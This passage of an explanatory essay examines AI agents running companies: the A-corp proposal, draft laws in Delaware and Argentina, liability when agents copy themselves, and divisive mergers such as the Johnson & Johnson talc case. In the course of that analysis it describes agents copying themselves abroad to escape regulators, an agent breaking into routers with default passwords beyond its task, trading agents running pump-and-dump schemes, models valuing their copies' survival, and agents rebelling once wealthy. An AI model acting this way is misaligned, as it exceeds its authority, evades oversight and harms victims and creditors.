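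Bayern had argued that this adds little, because software can already do all these things with the help of one willing person. Companies own most AI systems, and their managers can give the software as much control as they like. LoPucki replied that even an unscrupulous manager would refuse to do some things, whereas a program might act regardless of the harm it caused. The state can also threaten a manager with prison.

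LoPucki goes too far if he means that fines cannot influence software. Kurki argues that a program need only recognise that a fine or a shutdown would frustrate its goals, without fearing punishment. But the fine needed to deter it may be more than the company can lose. Suppose a company with $400,000 could earn $1 million from an illegal trade, and regulators catch one such trade in ten. A program that weighed expected gains against expected losses would refrain only if the fine exceeded $10 million. The company could lose at most the $1.4 million it would have after the trade, so it would gain $860,000 on average by breaking the law. The same expected gain would tempt a human manager, who would also have to consider a one-in-ten chance of prosecution.

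Copying makes enforcement even harder. LoPucki calculated that forming a company could take as little as an hour and cost as little as $70, and the program is a file that can be copied. If copies run companies in three countries, a court that dissolves one has no power over the others. A program could also move by forming a company abroad and dissolving the one at home. Suppose ten countries each have a 90% chance of banning such companies, and a program has a company in each. On average, one company would survive. If the countries decide independently, the chance that at least one survives is about 65%.

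When one person hides behind ten companies, a judge can treat the companies as one. LoPucki thinks copies of an AI agent would escape this because each company would have its own controller. That is debatable, because ten companies that follow identical instructions look much like ten companies with one owner. Even if a judge treated them as one, the judge would still need power over the company that held the money.

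*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre's recent version of LoPucki's warning. In their scenario, somebody registers thousands of software-run companies in the Marshall Islands, which already accept decentralised autonomous organisations, and the companies trade in America and Europe. When regulators pursue one, it goes to court and moves its assets to the others. Prosecutors might have to search millions of documents of machine reasoning to prove intent.

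Bayern and LoPucki agree that a company can form in one state and operate in others, which will apply the first state's rules to its internal affairs. Bayern infers that his method has to work in only one state, while LoPucki infers that no state can stop it alone. In 2005, Delaware earned more than a quarter of its revenue from companies, and a state that tightened its rules would lose customers to competing states. Bayern has also written that legislatures that disliked his method could simply amend their statutes, which is hard to reconcile with his view that one permissive state is enough.

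Detection is difficult too, because operating agreements are private. LoPucki cites an experiment in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms in 181 countries. Almost half the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. He also cites a forecast that a bill to make American companies disclose their real owners had a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from it.

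Bayern also argues that the law should deal with harm directly. Anonymous LLCs have long helped people hide their ownership of expensive apartments, and nobody concludes that LLCs are absurd. States can regulate, sue or dissolve a company run by software, just as they can any other company. He adds that nobody could prevent such companies, because a founder could falsely name a member.

This is a good argument against relying on the registry, but not against checks elsewhere. A company needs a bank account and a tax number to do much legitimate business, and since 2019 the IRS has required most applications for an employer's tax number to name a human being. Hoel and Aguirre would go further and require every company operating in a country to have an identifiable human who really controls it. They admit they have not worked out how to stop people from renting out their names. Making those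 people personally liable for the company's debts would at least make their names expensive to rent.

### Draft laws in Delaware and Argentina

No court appears to have ruled on whether a company with no members and software in charge is valid. If such a company exists, it would be hard to find because its filings would look like any other company's.

Delaware may become the first American state to recognise software as a manager. A draft bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Company, which AI agents could legally manage during a test under state supervision. According to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026), the company could sign contracts, own property and be sued. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill. The bill would also exempt many of the records that these companies give regulators from the state's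 freedom of information law. By 7 December it had cleared a legislative subcommittee, according to Markovic.

Delaware has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, so other states may well copy its choice. The draft could also weaken Bayern's argument, because a judge might ask why the legislature needed a new kind of company if the old ones already allowed software to run them.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a bill for companies that AI would operate, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Despite that title, each company would still need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to Stanciuc's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). Bayern's founder can avoid liability for the company's debts, but the promoter could not, and would therefore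 have a strong reason to supervise the software.

American laws deal with parts of the problem. At least four states prohibit AI personhood, but this would not affect an ordinary company run by software. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, is more useful to an injured person because it bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the map dealer withdrew from her company and its agent then harmed a customer, she could not use that argument, although she could still argue that she had done nothing wrong.

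### If agents could make contracts for themselves

If the law made an agent a legal person, the agent could be a party to its own contracts without acting through a company. Kurki argues that its business partners would have to be able to rely on it to adjust its future behaviour to what it has agreed, but that it would not have to experience understanding as a human does. A seller could judge this reliability more easily from the agent's record of deliveries and payments than from any theory of mind.

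The protections that capacity law gives people such as children would transfer badly to AI agents. If an agent could cancel a purchase because its model had misinterpreted the terms, it could keep its good bargains and cancel the bad ones. Sellers would also find it harder to tell an agent prone to such errors from a competent one than they usually do to tell a child from an adult.

Legislators might instead limit the kinds of contract an agent could make. English law once limited companies in this way. In *Ashbury Railway Carriage v Riche* (1875), the House of Lords held that a company registered to make railway carriages had no capacity to finance a railway in Belgium, so the contract was void even if every shareholder approved it. Courts presumed that outsiders had read the company's registered purposes, though few had. Under section 39 of the Companies Act 2006, nobody can now challenge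 the validity of a company's act on the ground that its constitution did not give it the capacity.

A limit on an agent's capacity would be fairer if trading partners could check it before every deal. Software can read a public register in a fraction of a second, far faster than a Victorian railway contractor could. A legislature could let an agent buy goods up to a registered sum, say $10,000, and make larger purchases binding only if a named human approves them. The seller of a $12,000 globe would then know whose approval to ask for before handing it over.

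## Which copy is responsible: the proposal for algorithmic corporations

A spending limit protects a seller only if the seller knows which agent is buying, and for whom. That is easy to know with one agent and one owner, but much harder when an agent copies itself and uses other companies' agents, and most of these agents have stopped running by the time anyone notices a problem. To address this, two law professors and a philosopher have proposed the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a new kind of company that humans would own and AI agents would run.

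### A faster connection, and a visit from the FBI

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030. A householder taps "Yes" when their phone offers to speed up the home internet. An agent running on a future version of Claude makes seventeen copies of itself. Some test the connection, and others consult an analysis service that uses an OpenAI model. A group of cheap agents running on Qwen, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, examines the router and looks for other access points nearby. Alexa, Amazon's home assistant, helps coordinate the work. Twenty minutes later, Alexa reports that the connection could be 60% better and offers technical details, which the householder declines.

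Three months later, two FBI agents knock at the door. The home network has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's, because some agent exploited a known weakness in their routers and entered default passwords. The householder asks Claude to investigate. Claude finds that the Qwen agents consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service, and passed on its data. Something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" then approved the route. MeshBoost says its agents only relay what users supply. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody knows whose Claude approved the route.

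The FBI agents call this a felony, but the federal statute on computer crime punishes only intentional access, and no human in the story seems to have intended any. The contractor might still sue for compensation. Before a court could decide whether anyone had been careless, it would have to know which agent got into the contractor's network and who was running it. Arbel and colleagues ask the even simpler question of how many AI actors the story contains. The eighteen Claudes could count as one agent or as eighteen, and the small Qwen agents might only be parts of something larger.

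### Thin and thick identity

Thin identity, in their terms, connects an agent's act to the human behind it, much as banks' customer checks let investigators trace a payment to a person. If a criminal had set up a fake optimisation service to trap the householder's agents, the police would need the criminal's name. If a developer had been careless, the contractor would need to know which one. But even owners who have done nothing wrong have a reason to make tracing difficult, because anyone who uses an agent risks liability. Starting another instance is also far easier than stealing an identity or setting up a shell company.

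Thick identity divides AI systems into units that last over time and have stable, coherent goals, so that a sanction can reach the unit that did the harm. A system has a goal in this sense if it keeps adjusting its behaviour to bring about some result, whether or not it is conscious.

Arbel and colleagues explain the need for thick identity with a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. Walmart should pay if it hired or supervised the employee badly. But a legal system that could punish only Walmart would be absurd, because the employee knows the plan and can prevent the killings by not committing them. Punishing only an agent's owner would also fall short, because the owner may be dead, abroad or bankrupt, and even a careful owner cannot check every step without losing the benefit of having an agent. Agents also do things nobody asked for. In one study, AI agents that researchers had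 trained to trade shares started to run pump-and-dump schemes, which push up a price to sell at the top.

Arbel and colleagues, like Kurki, think that a sanction can work without fear if it makes the agent's goal harder to achieve. An agent that has to keep a warehouse stocked will do worse after a court takes the money for new stock, and a competent agent would allow for that risk. They have built an online simulation in which anyone can change the legal penalties and see how language models respond. It is useful evidence that models can take a penalty into account, but weaker evidence about an agent in the middle of a long task, when the penalty is months away.

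### Anna and Betty

Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does something wrong. If Betty does not care about Anna, no punishment will change Betty's behaviour, because it always falls on Anna.

Now suppose that each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, and neither minds which. Punishing only one of them then won't deter them, even if the court picks the right one. Anna will confess to everything Betty does, and will give her own money to Betty before a court can take it. A court has to punish both of these devoted twins to deter them, whereas with the indifferent twins it should punish only the one who did wrong. A Brazilian court faced a version of this problem in a paternity case. A DNA test could not show which of two identical twin brothers was the father and neither admitted it, so the court ordered both to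 pay child support.

Which of the map dealer's two agents should be held responsible would also depend on their goals. If the European copy pursues the success of the whole shop, a fine that doesn't reduce the Chicago agent's money may not deter it. If each agent pursues only its own sales, fining the Chicago agent for the European copy's deal in Antwerp would deter neither agent. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that at least some models behave as if the survival of their copies mattered to them.

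### Six difficulties in telling agents apart

Arbel and colleagues list six reasons why nobody can yet sort AI systems into units of this kind:

- **Swarms.** One agent can start many instances of itself, and it is hard to say whether each has its own goals or they all share one set.
- **Cooperation across models.** Agents from different developers can work together so closely that the choice of model says little about who is acting with whom.
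- **Gradual replacement.** An agent may get new weights, then new instructions, then a new memory, like the ship of Theseus, whose crew replaced every plank. No particular change clearly marks the end of the old agent.
- **Rapid creation and destruction.** Some instances exist for seconds and others for years, so one rule is unlikely to suit them all.
- **Copying.** A copy may include only the weights, or also the instructions, or the whole history. When two copies each carry part of the original's history, either could claim to be the original.
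- **Limits on observation.** Anyone who holds the weights can look at the numbers, but nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from them. Two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

Even if a court adopted a philosopher's theory of what makes two instances the same agent, it might be unable to apply the theory because it would lack evidence about their goals. It would also have to repeat the inquiry in every case.

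### How an A-corp would work

The proposal lets a court skip the inquiry. It would ask only which company authorised the act. The system would work as follows:

1. Humans form the company and enter their names as owners in a register. If they sell it, the sale takes effect only when the register records it. The company gets a unique number and can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.
2. The company gets a secret digital key for signing its acts. The register publishes a matching public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not forge one.
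3. The owners give the secret key to an AI manager, which can then do anything the company can lawfully do.
4. The manager issues tokens, which are limited permissions, to other agents. In the story, one Claude instance could inspect the network settings but not change them, another could spend up to $100, and the Qwen agents could only make a list of nearby routers. A token can expire, and the manager can cancel it.
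5. Before dealing with an agent, a bank or seller checks its signature and its limits against the register.
6. The law treats every signed act as the company's own. If the act was wrongful, a court can take the company's assets.

The fourth and fifth steps use technology that offices already rely on. A company that uses the messaging service Slack gives different employees different permissions, and if somebody steals a laptop, it cancels only that login. Under the proposal, an investigator could also trace a suspicious purchase from the token to the secret key, and from there to the owners.

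The sixth step is stricter than ordinary company law. If a Walmart cashier robs a customer's house after work, Walmart can argue that the robbery was not part of the job. An A-corp could not make that argument about a sub-agent, because the sub-agent would have no legal existence. Everything the sub-agent did with a token would be the company's act, and the sub-agent could not own anything.

Human owners would have limited liability, so they could normally lose only what they had invested. Arbel and colleagues argue that if no human could have prevented the harm, making one pay will not prevent the next, and that limited liability would give people a reason to register. Courts could still pursue owners who left the company with too little money, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud, and people would remain liable for instructing an agent to do wrong or for building one carelessly.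 The first argument overlooks the effect of liability on how many agents people run. A householder who had to pay for every accident might put up with a slow connection instead of running an agent to fix it. Arbel and colleagues are willing to change the rule if experience shows that owners should pay more.

Suppose the map dealer's European copy falsely tells a collector in Ghent that a map has never been restored, and the collector loses €30,000. The copy controls €10,000 and the Chicago agent controls €50,000.

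| Legal rule | Who owes the €30,000 | What the collector recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Today's law, with agents as things | The dealer | €30,000, if she can pay |
| Each copy is a person, liable only for its own acts | The European copy | €10,000 |
| Each copy is a person, liable for all copies' acts | Both copies | €30,000 |
| One A-corp runs both copies | The A-corp | €30,000 |
| Each copy runs its own A-corp | The European A-corp | €10,000, unless a court makes someone else pay |

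Today's law protects the collector best of the five, because it does not matter which copy spoke. Choosing between the copies is necessary only if the agents hold the money themselves or the dealer cannot pay. A single A-corp gives the same result as holding every copy liable for the others, but does not require a finding that the copies share their goals. Dividing debts that existed before an agent split is a separate problem.

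### Why an A-corp might settle on one set of goals

One company could contain hundreds of agents with conflicting aims, and punishing it would then be like punishing a crowd. Arbel and colleagues predict that A-corps will resolve this problem on their own. They start from what they call the resource constraint thesis, which holds that an agent needs money and equipment to achieve any goal, and computing power to run at all. If agents can hold these resources only through A-corps, an agent managing an A-corp can no longer pursue its goal once it lets the company's money run out.

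The manager therefore has a reason to choose its colleagues carefully. Suppose the manager has to book a flight to Istanbul, and a second instance of the same model, instructed to book one to Copenhagen, asks for access to the account. If the manager hands over the secret key, it may end up with a flight to Copenhagen and no legal remedy. So it might let the other instance only look up the price of a car to the airport, and give it more access later if all goes well. The other instance has a reason to accept because it has no money of its own. An A-corp could even pay such helpers by letting them spend a small share of its resources on their own aims.

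The same reasoning applies to exact copies. The manager can trust a copy with the key if its goal is for the user to get help from somebody, but each copy is a rival if its goal is to be the one who helps.

Managers will sometimes misjudge other agents, and Arbel and colleagues expect competition to deal with the results. If a company's powerful agents have conflicting goals, each will rush to spend the company's money before the others do, and the company will fail. In the long run, most surviving companies will be those whose powerful agents pursue compatible goals. Courts can then punish the company as if it were one agent, without knowing how many agents it contains or what they are trying to do. Arbel and colleagues summarize this by saying that A-corps "create markets for personal identity".

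### Does the prediction hold?

No A-corp exists, so nobody has observed this process. Arbel and colleagues argue from theory and from the history of human companies, which hire carefully and watch their staff, and go bankrupt if they do this badly. But many large companies survive for decades with departments that work against each other. Bankruptcy is also slow, and meanwhile the victims of badly run companies bear the losses.

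Human companies have another source of discipline that A-corps would lack. A cashier who steals can go to prison and may never get another job in a shop. In an A-corp, the manager could only cancel a sub-agent's token or switch it off, which may do little to deter an instance that has already finished its task. The law could punish only the company, which recreates the Walmart problem. Arbel and colleagues argue that punishing only the employer is not enough.

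The argument also assumes that the agents have something to lose. But the human owners can take the company's profits every month, so a court judgment would fall mainly on them, and the agents would lose only the working funds they needed for their tasks. Arbel and colleagues accept that an owner might strip the assets from a company whose agents had strayed from its purpose. They suggest that owners of profitable A-corps might prefer to pay the agents a salary by letting them spend some of the money as they like. Even so, a manager whose only task ends tonight has little reason to worry about a judgment next year.

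Competition also rewards companies for staying solvent, whether or not they obey the law. An A-corp whose agents cooperated smoothly on a profitable fraud would survive until somebody caught it. The company also cannot lose more than it owns, however much harm it does. Arbel and colleagues list one-off catastrophes among the objections they will answer, but their replies do not address them.

Researchers could test part of the prediction now by giving groups of agents keys, budgets and conflicting instructions, fining some of the groups for misconduct, and seeing whether the survivors become more coherent and better behaved. It would be unwise to make the law depend on the answer before someone runs this test.

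### Stolen keys, unsigned acts and cheap companies

The rule that every signed act belongs to the company is harsh when somebody steals the key. If the manager shares its powers with an agent that misuses them, the company bears the loss. A strict reading would also make the company pay for frauds that a hacker signed with a stolen key. The rule gives every A-corp a strong reason to guard its key. American banking law keeps that incentive but is less severe. If a bank has followed a reasonable security procedure that it agreed with a business customer, the customer usually bears the loss from an unauthorised payment. But the bank bears it if the customer can prove that the breach did not come from the customer's staff or systems. The same exception would suit A-corps.

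Unsigned acts, such as the break-in in the opening story, are a more serious difficulty. A seller can demand a signature before handing over a globe, but an agent can log in to a router with a default password without signing anything. Arbel and colleagues say that without the certificate the A-corp has, for legal purposes, done nothing. Taken literally, this would let a company escape liability for a burglary if its agents signed only their legitimate business. Investigators could still look for signed acts around the unsigned one, such as a payment to MeshBoost or a bill for computing power. The law would also need a rule that a company is responsible for whatever its agents do while they run on computing power it pays for, signed or not.

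If companies are cheap, a business can also escape liability by splitting itself up. Suppose a business has $1 million and a 5% chance of causing $1 million of damage this year. As one A-corp, its expected liability is $50,000. If it divides its work and money equally among twenty A-corps, the one that causes the damage can pay only $50,000, so the expected liability falls to $2,500. Splitting up is worthwhile as long as each of the nineteen extra companies costs less than $2,500. LoPucki put the cost of an ordinary company at as little as $70.

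Arbel and colleagues discuss splitting a business into many A-corps in a footnote. They expect the cost of registering and funding each company to discourage it, and they point out that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers. But some businesses do divide themselves in this way. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued Carlton, alleging that he was a shareholder in ten companies that each owned two cabs and carried the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. New York's highest court refused to let the pedestrian sue Carlton personally on those facts alone, but allowed him to amend his complaint. Requiring each A-corp to have enough capital or insurance to cover a typical accident would be a better safeguard than relying on the inconvenience of splitting, because it would remove most of the gain.

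### Agents that never register

Courts would not enforce contracts made by an agent without an A-corp, so sellers who want legal protection would have a reason to insist on registration. Arbel and colleagues think this would be insufficient. Some people are harmed by companies they never chose to deal with, such as a pedestrian hit by a company's car, and so cannot insist on registration beforehand. Agents can also lie about their registration, some buyers and sellers prefer secrecy, and others would rather not know whom they are dealing with.

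They would therefore eventually make registration compulsory for agents that deal with the public, and require businesses to check that agents are registered. A business that failed to check could share the liability, and the financial system would shut out unregistered agents. Sellers would see only that an agent's credentials were valid, not who owned it, as with a credit card. A lighter version would cover only risky fields such as finance, health care and driving.

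Agents on private hardware could avoid these checks, as well as the registry that Blycha and colleagues propose. Sellers of computing power who prefer anonymous customers could also avoid the checks. Arbel and colleagues concede that an international scheme would be slow to arrive, but expect other countries to follow if large economies act first.

In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel and colleagues support the basic idea of Argentina's bill for companies run by AI and its rule that a company must pay for the harm its agents cause. But for identification, the bill requires little more than a declaration in the company's charter and the word "Automatizada" in its name. It does not provide for a register of keys, so a victim may not be able to show which company's agent did the damage.

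Stanciuc describes a requirement for a human legal representative, which would give the victim someone to sue once the company was known but would not help to find the company. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the government decided in August, after criticism, to change the part of the bill on automated companies. The bill was still under debate in late September, according to iProfesional's *Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin empleados* (2026).

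### Rich A-corps

Successful A-corps would accumulate wealth, and AI systems might end up controlling much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that automation will produce large gains in any case, and that without A-corps the money may go to the few companies that own the best models. Because an A-corp's assets would be on record, governments could tax them and spend the money on people who lose their jobs, or on a basic income for everyone. These taxes might do less economic damage than taxes on human work, since an AI may not value leisure and so may have no reason to work less when taxed. Voters could also keep A-corps out of critical industries or let them grow only after years of good conduct.

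These policies are reasonable, but they depend on human voters keeping political control. American companies may spend unlimited sums on election campaigns, independently of the candidates, and A-corps could claim the same right unless the law withheld it. This reply is also in tension with the argument about sanctions. Fines steer the agents only if the agents control money they can spend on their own goals, and the more money they control, the more serious the worry about AI wealth becomes.

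An agent might also behave well only until its company was rich enough for it to rebel. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could seize the company's assets, that a lawful way to earn money makes rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would defend a legal order they profit from. The last point is doubtful if thousands of A-corps run on the same weights, because whatever led one manager to rebel might lead the others to do the same. Arbel and colleagues do suggest that governments could require variety in training, so that AI systems do not all have the same goals.

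The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that Argentina's plan would give companies run by AI a master key to our financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues answer that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that it is better if they do so under registered names and with assets a court can reach. This is a strong argument for registration but a weaker one for letting agents run companies, since a government could require owners to register their agents and still treat the agents as tools.

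### Is human accountability enough?

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch 2025) argues for refining tort law rather than creating new legal persons. Herbosch uses economic analysis to ask which rules would give developers and users the right incentives to take care, and finds that AI resembles traditional products more than many scholars suppose. It may be hard to prove that an AI system contributed to an injury, but courts have found ways to handle the same difficulty when a doctor's mistake may have harmed a patient who was already ill. He would also treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would help victims because American law generally holds manufacturers liable for such defects however careful they were.

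Herbosch argues that making agents legal persons would be more complicated than it looks. Legislators would have to define an agent's capacity, give it property and arrange for humans to represent it. The A-corp does all three, through tokens, company assets and human owners, but it requires a large new system. Herbosch also argues that today's agents are too limited to manage without human representatives. Arbel and colleagues consider that point dated, and agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But more capable agents do not necessarily make human liability less effective, since employers have long paid for the mistakes of highly skilled staff whose work they could not check.

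Human liability is harder to apply when agents from several companies work together. In a blog post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan describes a user's agent that passes work to a second company's agent, which calls a third. No human chose this combination, but the law on defective components assumes that a manufacturer selected the parts in advance, and employer-style liability assumes that somebody authorised the act. California's AB 316 prevents defendants from blaming the AI but does not settle how the three companies should divide liability. Without a record of what each agent told the next, a victim may be unable to prove which one caused the harm.

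Srinivasan proposes three changes that would still treat agents as things in law. Every transfer of work between agents would be logged, every agent would carry a verifiable link to its developer, and legislators would decide how to share liability. They could make each company liable for the whole loss, divide it according to fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. If the householder's Claude had been the coordinator, the contractor could claim first against Anthropic, which could then try to shift the loss to MeshBoost or whoever was running the unidentified build.

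This would be enough for most accidents, and it would give the contractor someone to sue whether or not the agents responded to fines. The A-corp has an advantage when every human was careful, or when the responsible human is dead or out of reach. Even then, much of the benefit comes from the money a court can seize, and insurance could provide that money without any theory about agents' goals. The register of owners and keys is therefore the most valuable part of the A-corp proposal, because it would help a court under either approach.

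### Less legal standing for agents that can copy themselves

An A-corp could contain any number of copies, but *Legal Personhood—Three Prong Bundle Theory*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, proposes giving an agent fewer rights the more easily it could copy itself out of a court's reach.

A court would apply three tests to each right separately. An agent that claimed freedom of speech would have to show that it could understand and exercise the right. It would also have to be able to understand and keep the duties that come with it, such as the duty not to libel people. And the court or the police would have to be able to impose the consequences if it broke those duties. American courts have used similar reasoning about animals, refusing to treat chimpanzees as legal persons partly because nobody can hold a chimpanzee to a legal duty.

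An agent confined to one server could pass the third test fairly easily, because the police could seize the server. If an upgrade let it spread across a network, a court would have to reassess it and might take away some of its rights. The agent could also gain rights by settling on a single server or in a robot body and proving that it had never made a copy. Its rights could grow without any change in the agent if the police acquired better tools or governments regulated computing networks more tightly.

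This proposal is attractive because it rewards an agent for staying within reach of the courts. One commenter on the post pointed out that being punishable is valuable because it makes you safer to deal with, so agents might build ways of being punished into themselves.

However, proving that no copy exists would be very hard. Copying a file may leave no trace in the original, and whoever runs the server may also control its logs. Someone other than the agent can usually copy it too, and almost anyone can if the model's weights are downloadable. An agent could then lose rights because a stranger was able to copy it.

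Another commenter asked what the court would be testing, since it could be a model's weights, the data from one conversation or a particular set of disks. The post's author suggested some combination of the weights, the text the model is working from and a setting that shapes its personality. If a million copies claimed the same bank account, the author expected a technical solution, probably a unique identifier for each digital mind from its creation. Agents without one would have few rights or none.

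An agent's identifier can be copied along with the rest of the agent, unless an outside register accepts only one holder at a time. With such a register, the forum proposal would come close to the A-corp, where the power to copy matters less because a court can seize the company's account however many copies have used it. A legislature applying the third test could therefore ask what a court can seize, rather than whether the agent can copy itself. An agent with a registered fund of $50,000 might have the right to make contracts up to that amount until the fund was empty. But no fund would make it possible to imprison an agent, so the test would still weigh against granting any right whose abuse money cannot repair.

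## Who owes the debts when an agent splits

A registered fund protects creditors only while the money stays in it. An agent that owed $900,000 might copy itself, give the copy its money, keep the debts and shut down. Personal debt law has no rule for this, because a human debtor cannot become two people. The closest human equivalents are divorce and death. A divorce court can order one spouse to repay a joint loan, but the bank can still collect from either of them. After a death, a creditor the executor overlooked can often collect from the heirs, up to the value of what each inherited.

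When an agent forks today, any debts stay with the person or company that owns it. If agents ever owed debts of their own, the obvious model would be the law on companies that split, on which Texas and the European Union have chosen opposite rules.

### Dividing a company in Texas

Texas law treats the division of a company as a type of merger. According to the Texas Secretary of State's *Form 621*, a company can divide into two or more new companies, or survive and create new ones. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business Organizations Code*, the company must write a plan that allocates its property and debts among the resulting companies. Once the plan takes effect, a creditor can normally claim only from the company that received the debt. The code does not give creditors a vote on the plan.

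There are two exceptions. If the plan does not allocate a debt, all the resulting companies are jointly and severally liable for it, so the creditor can claim the whole sum from any of them. If the original company survives, it remains liable for the debts it already had, even if the plan gives them to another company. To leave its debts behind, a company therefore has to cease to exist and continue as new companies. An AI agent could easily do the equivalent by stopping the original and starting two copies.

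### The talc bankruptcies

The best-known use of the Texas procedure concerns Johnson's Baby Powder, which a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson made from talc for over a century. Thousands of people sued, alleging that asbestos in the talc had given them ovarian cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the tissue around organs such as the lungs. Johnson & Johnson denies that its talc contained asbestos or causes cancer.

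The subsidiary, which the courts call Old Consumer, split in October 2021. It first merged into a Texas company, which divided in two and ceased to exist, according to Hunton's *Texas Divisive Mergers Remain Viable After Third Circuit Appellate Decision*. According to a summary in Justia's *In re* (2023), New Consumer received almost all the productive business, including Tylenol and Band-Aid, while LTL Management received the talc liabilities and a promise of funding from its parent companies. LTL also got $6 million in cash and some royalty income.

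Within days, LTL filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which suspends lawsuits while a company works out how to pay its creditors. The bankruptcy court extended the suspension to Johnson & Johnson and New Consumer, although neither was bankrupt. Lawyers call a division followed by a bankruptcy the Texas two-step.

A federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ordered the case dismissed in January 2023. Its opinion, as amended in *In Re* (2023), limits Chapter 11 to "entities facing financial distress". LTL was not in distress, because the funding agreement gave it access to about $61.5 billion. The judges did not decide whether a company may use a division to get rid of the liability for a bad product, leaving that to "another day and another case".

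LTL filed again within hours of the dismissal, this time with a smaller funding agreement. Its chief legal officer admitted that the company had agreed to shrink the funding to resolve the court's concerns. The bankruptcy court dismissed the second case too, and the Third Circuit upheld that decision in 2024, again because LTL was not in financial distress.

Johnson & Johnson then divided the claims themselves. Claims over ovarian and other gynaecological cancers went to a company called Red River Talc, and mesothelioma claims to another called Pecos River Talc. Red River filed for bankruptcy in Houston in September 2024, offering about $8 billion. Johnson & Johnson announced that 83% of current claimants supported the plan.

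Judge Christopher Lopez rejected the plan on 31 March 2025 and dismissed the case. The plan would have released claims against companies that were not bankrupt, including claims held by people who had not agreed. The Supreme Court had forbidden such releases in 2024, in a case about Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson's "Red River" Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025) reports that the judge refused to make an exception for plans that claim to pay everyone in full. He also criticised the "unreasonably short voting time", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Mealey's *U.S. Bankruptcy Judge Will Not Reconsider Dismissal Of Red River Talc Case* (2025) reports that he declined to reconsider in April. The company did not appeal.

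The claims returned to the ordinary courts. By March 2026 about 75,000 people were suing Johnson & Johnson or its affiliates, according to the company's quarterly report (Johnson & Johnson, 2026). On 22 July, after the experts in two test cases had withdrawn, a federal judge ordered the claimants in about 69,000 of these cases to show why the court should not dismiss their claims (Claims Journal, *Judge Casts Doubt on 69,000 Cases Alleging J&J Talc Caused Cancer*, 2026). Five days later Johnson & Johnson (2026) announced a $5.5 billion settlement, on condition that at least 95% of the remaining claimants take part.

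The latest ruling therefore concerns medical evidence, not the division. The talc courts never decided whether the claimants could have recovered from New Consumer if LTL had run out of money. The Congressional Research Service's *Third Circuit Dismisses Johnson & Johnson Bankruptcy and Novel Mass-Tort Approach* makes the same point about the 2023 decision. The case is good evidence that American judges will not readily let a rich group use bankruptcy to deal with claims it has moved into a new company. It is much weaker evidence about a small company that divides and never files for bankruptcy.

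### The European rule

The EU's Company Law Directive of 2017 contains a rule that dates from 1982. When a public company divides and the company that took over a debt does not pay it, the other resulting companies are jointly and severally liable for it. A member state may cap this liability at the net assets each company received in the division. It may also drop the rule if a court supervises the division and a majority of creditors, holding three-quarters of the debt, agree.

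Germany applies the rule without a cap, but for most debts the other companies' liability ends after five years. If a company divides across a border within the EU, the cap is compulsory.

### One split under both rules

Suppose the map dealer's agent runs a company with assets of $1,000,000 and debts of $900,000. The company splits in two and ceases to exist. A new Chicago company gets $950,000 and no debts, and a new Antwerp company gets $50,000 and all the debts.

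| Rule | Whom the creditors can claim from | What they recover |
|---|---|---|
| No split | The original company | $900,000 (100%) |
| Texas, if the plan gives the debts to Antwerp | Antwerp only | $50,000 (5.6%) |
| Texas, if the plan does not allocate the debts | Either company | $900,000 (100%) |
| EU without a cap | Antwerp, then Chicago for the missing $850,000 | $900,000 (100%) |
| EU with a cap | Antwerp, then Chicago for up to $950,000 | $900,000 (100%) |

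Before the split, the dealer's shares were worth $100,000, the difference between assets and debts. Under the Texas plan she would own a company worth $950,000 with no debts. She would gain $850,000, and the creditors would lose the same amount.

The cap makes no difference here because Chicago received more than the creditors are still owed. It matters if one company later does better than the other. Suppose each company got $500,000 and Antwerp again took all the debts. Antwerp then loses $300,000 on bad purchases, while Chicago earns $300,000. Antwerp can pay $200,000. With the cap, Chicago owes another $500,000, so the creditors recover $700,000 in total. Without the cap, Chicago owes the full $700,000 shortfall, and the creditors recover everything. They would also have recovered everything without a split, because the profits would have offset the losses.

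### Gifts that leave a debtor unable to pay

A court would probably not uphold the Texas result in the table. English law has let creditors undo transfers made to cheat them since the sixteenth century. In *Twyne's Case* (1601), a farmer named Pierce, who owed money to two men, secretly gave everything he had to one of them but kept shearing the sheep and marking them as his own. The court held that the gift was fraudulent.

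Most American states now have versions of a uniform act on fraudulent transfers. A court can undo a transfer if the debtor intended to hinder, delay or defraud creditors. It can also do so without proof of intent if the debtor received too little in return and could not pay its debts afterwards. The Chicago company gave nothing for its $950,000, and the Antwerp company began with debts eighteen times its assets. The creditors could therefore hope to recover the missing $850,000 from Chicago. But they would have to sue, usually within four years, and anyone who had bought a map from Chicago honestly and at a fair price would keep it.

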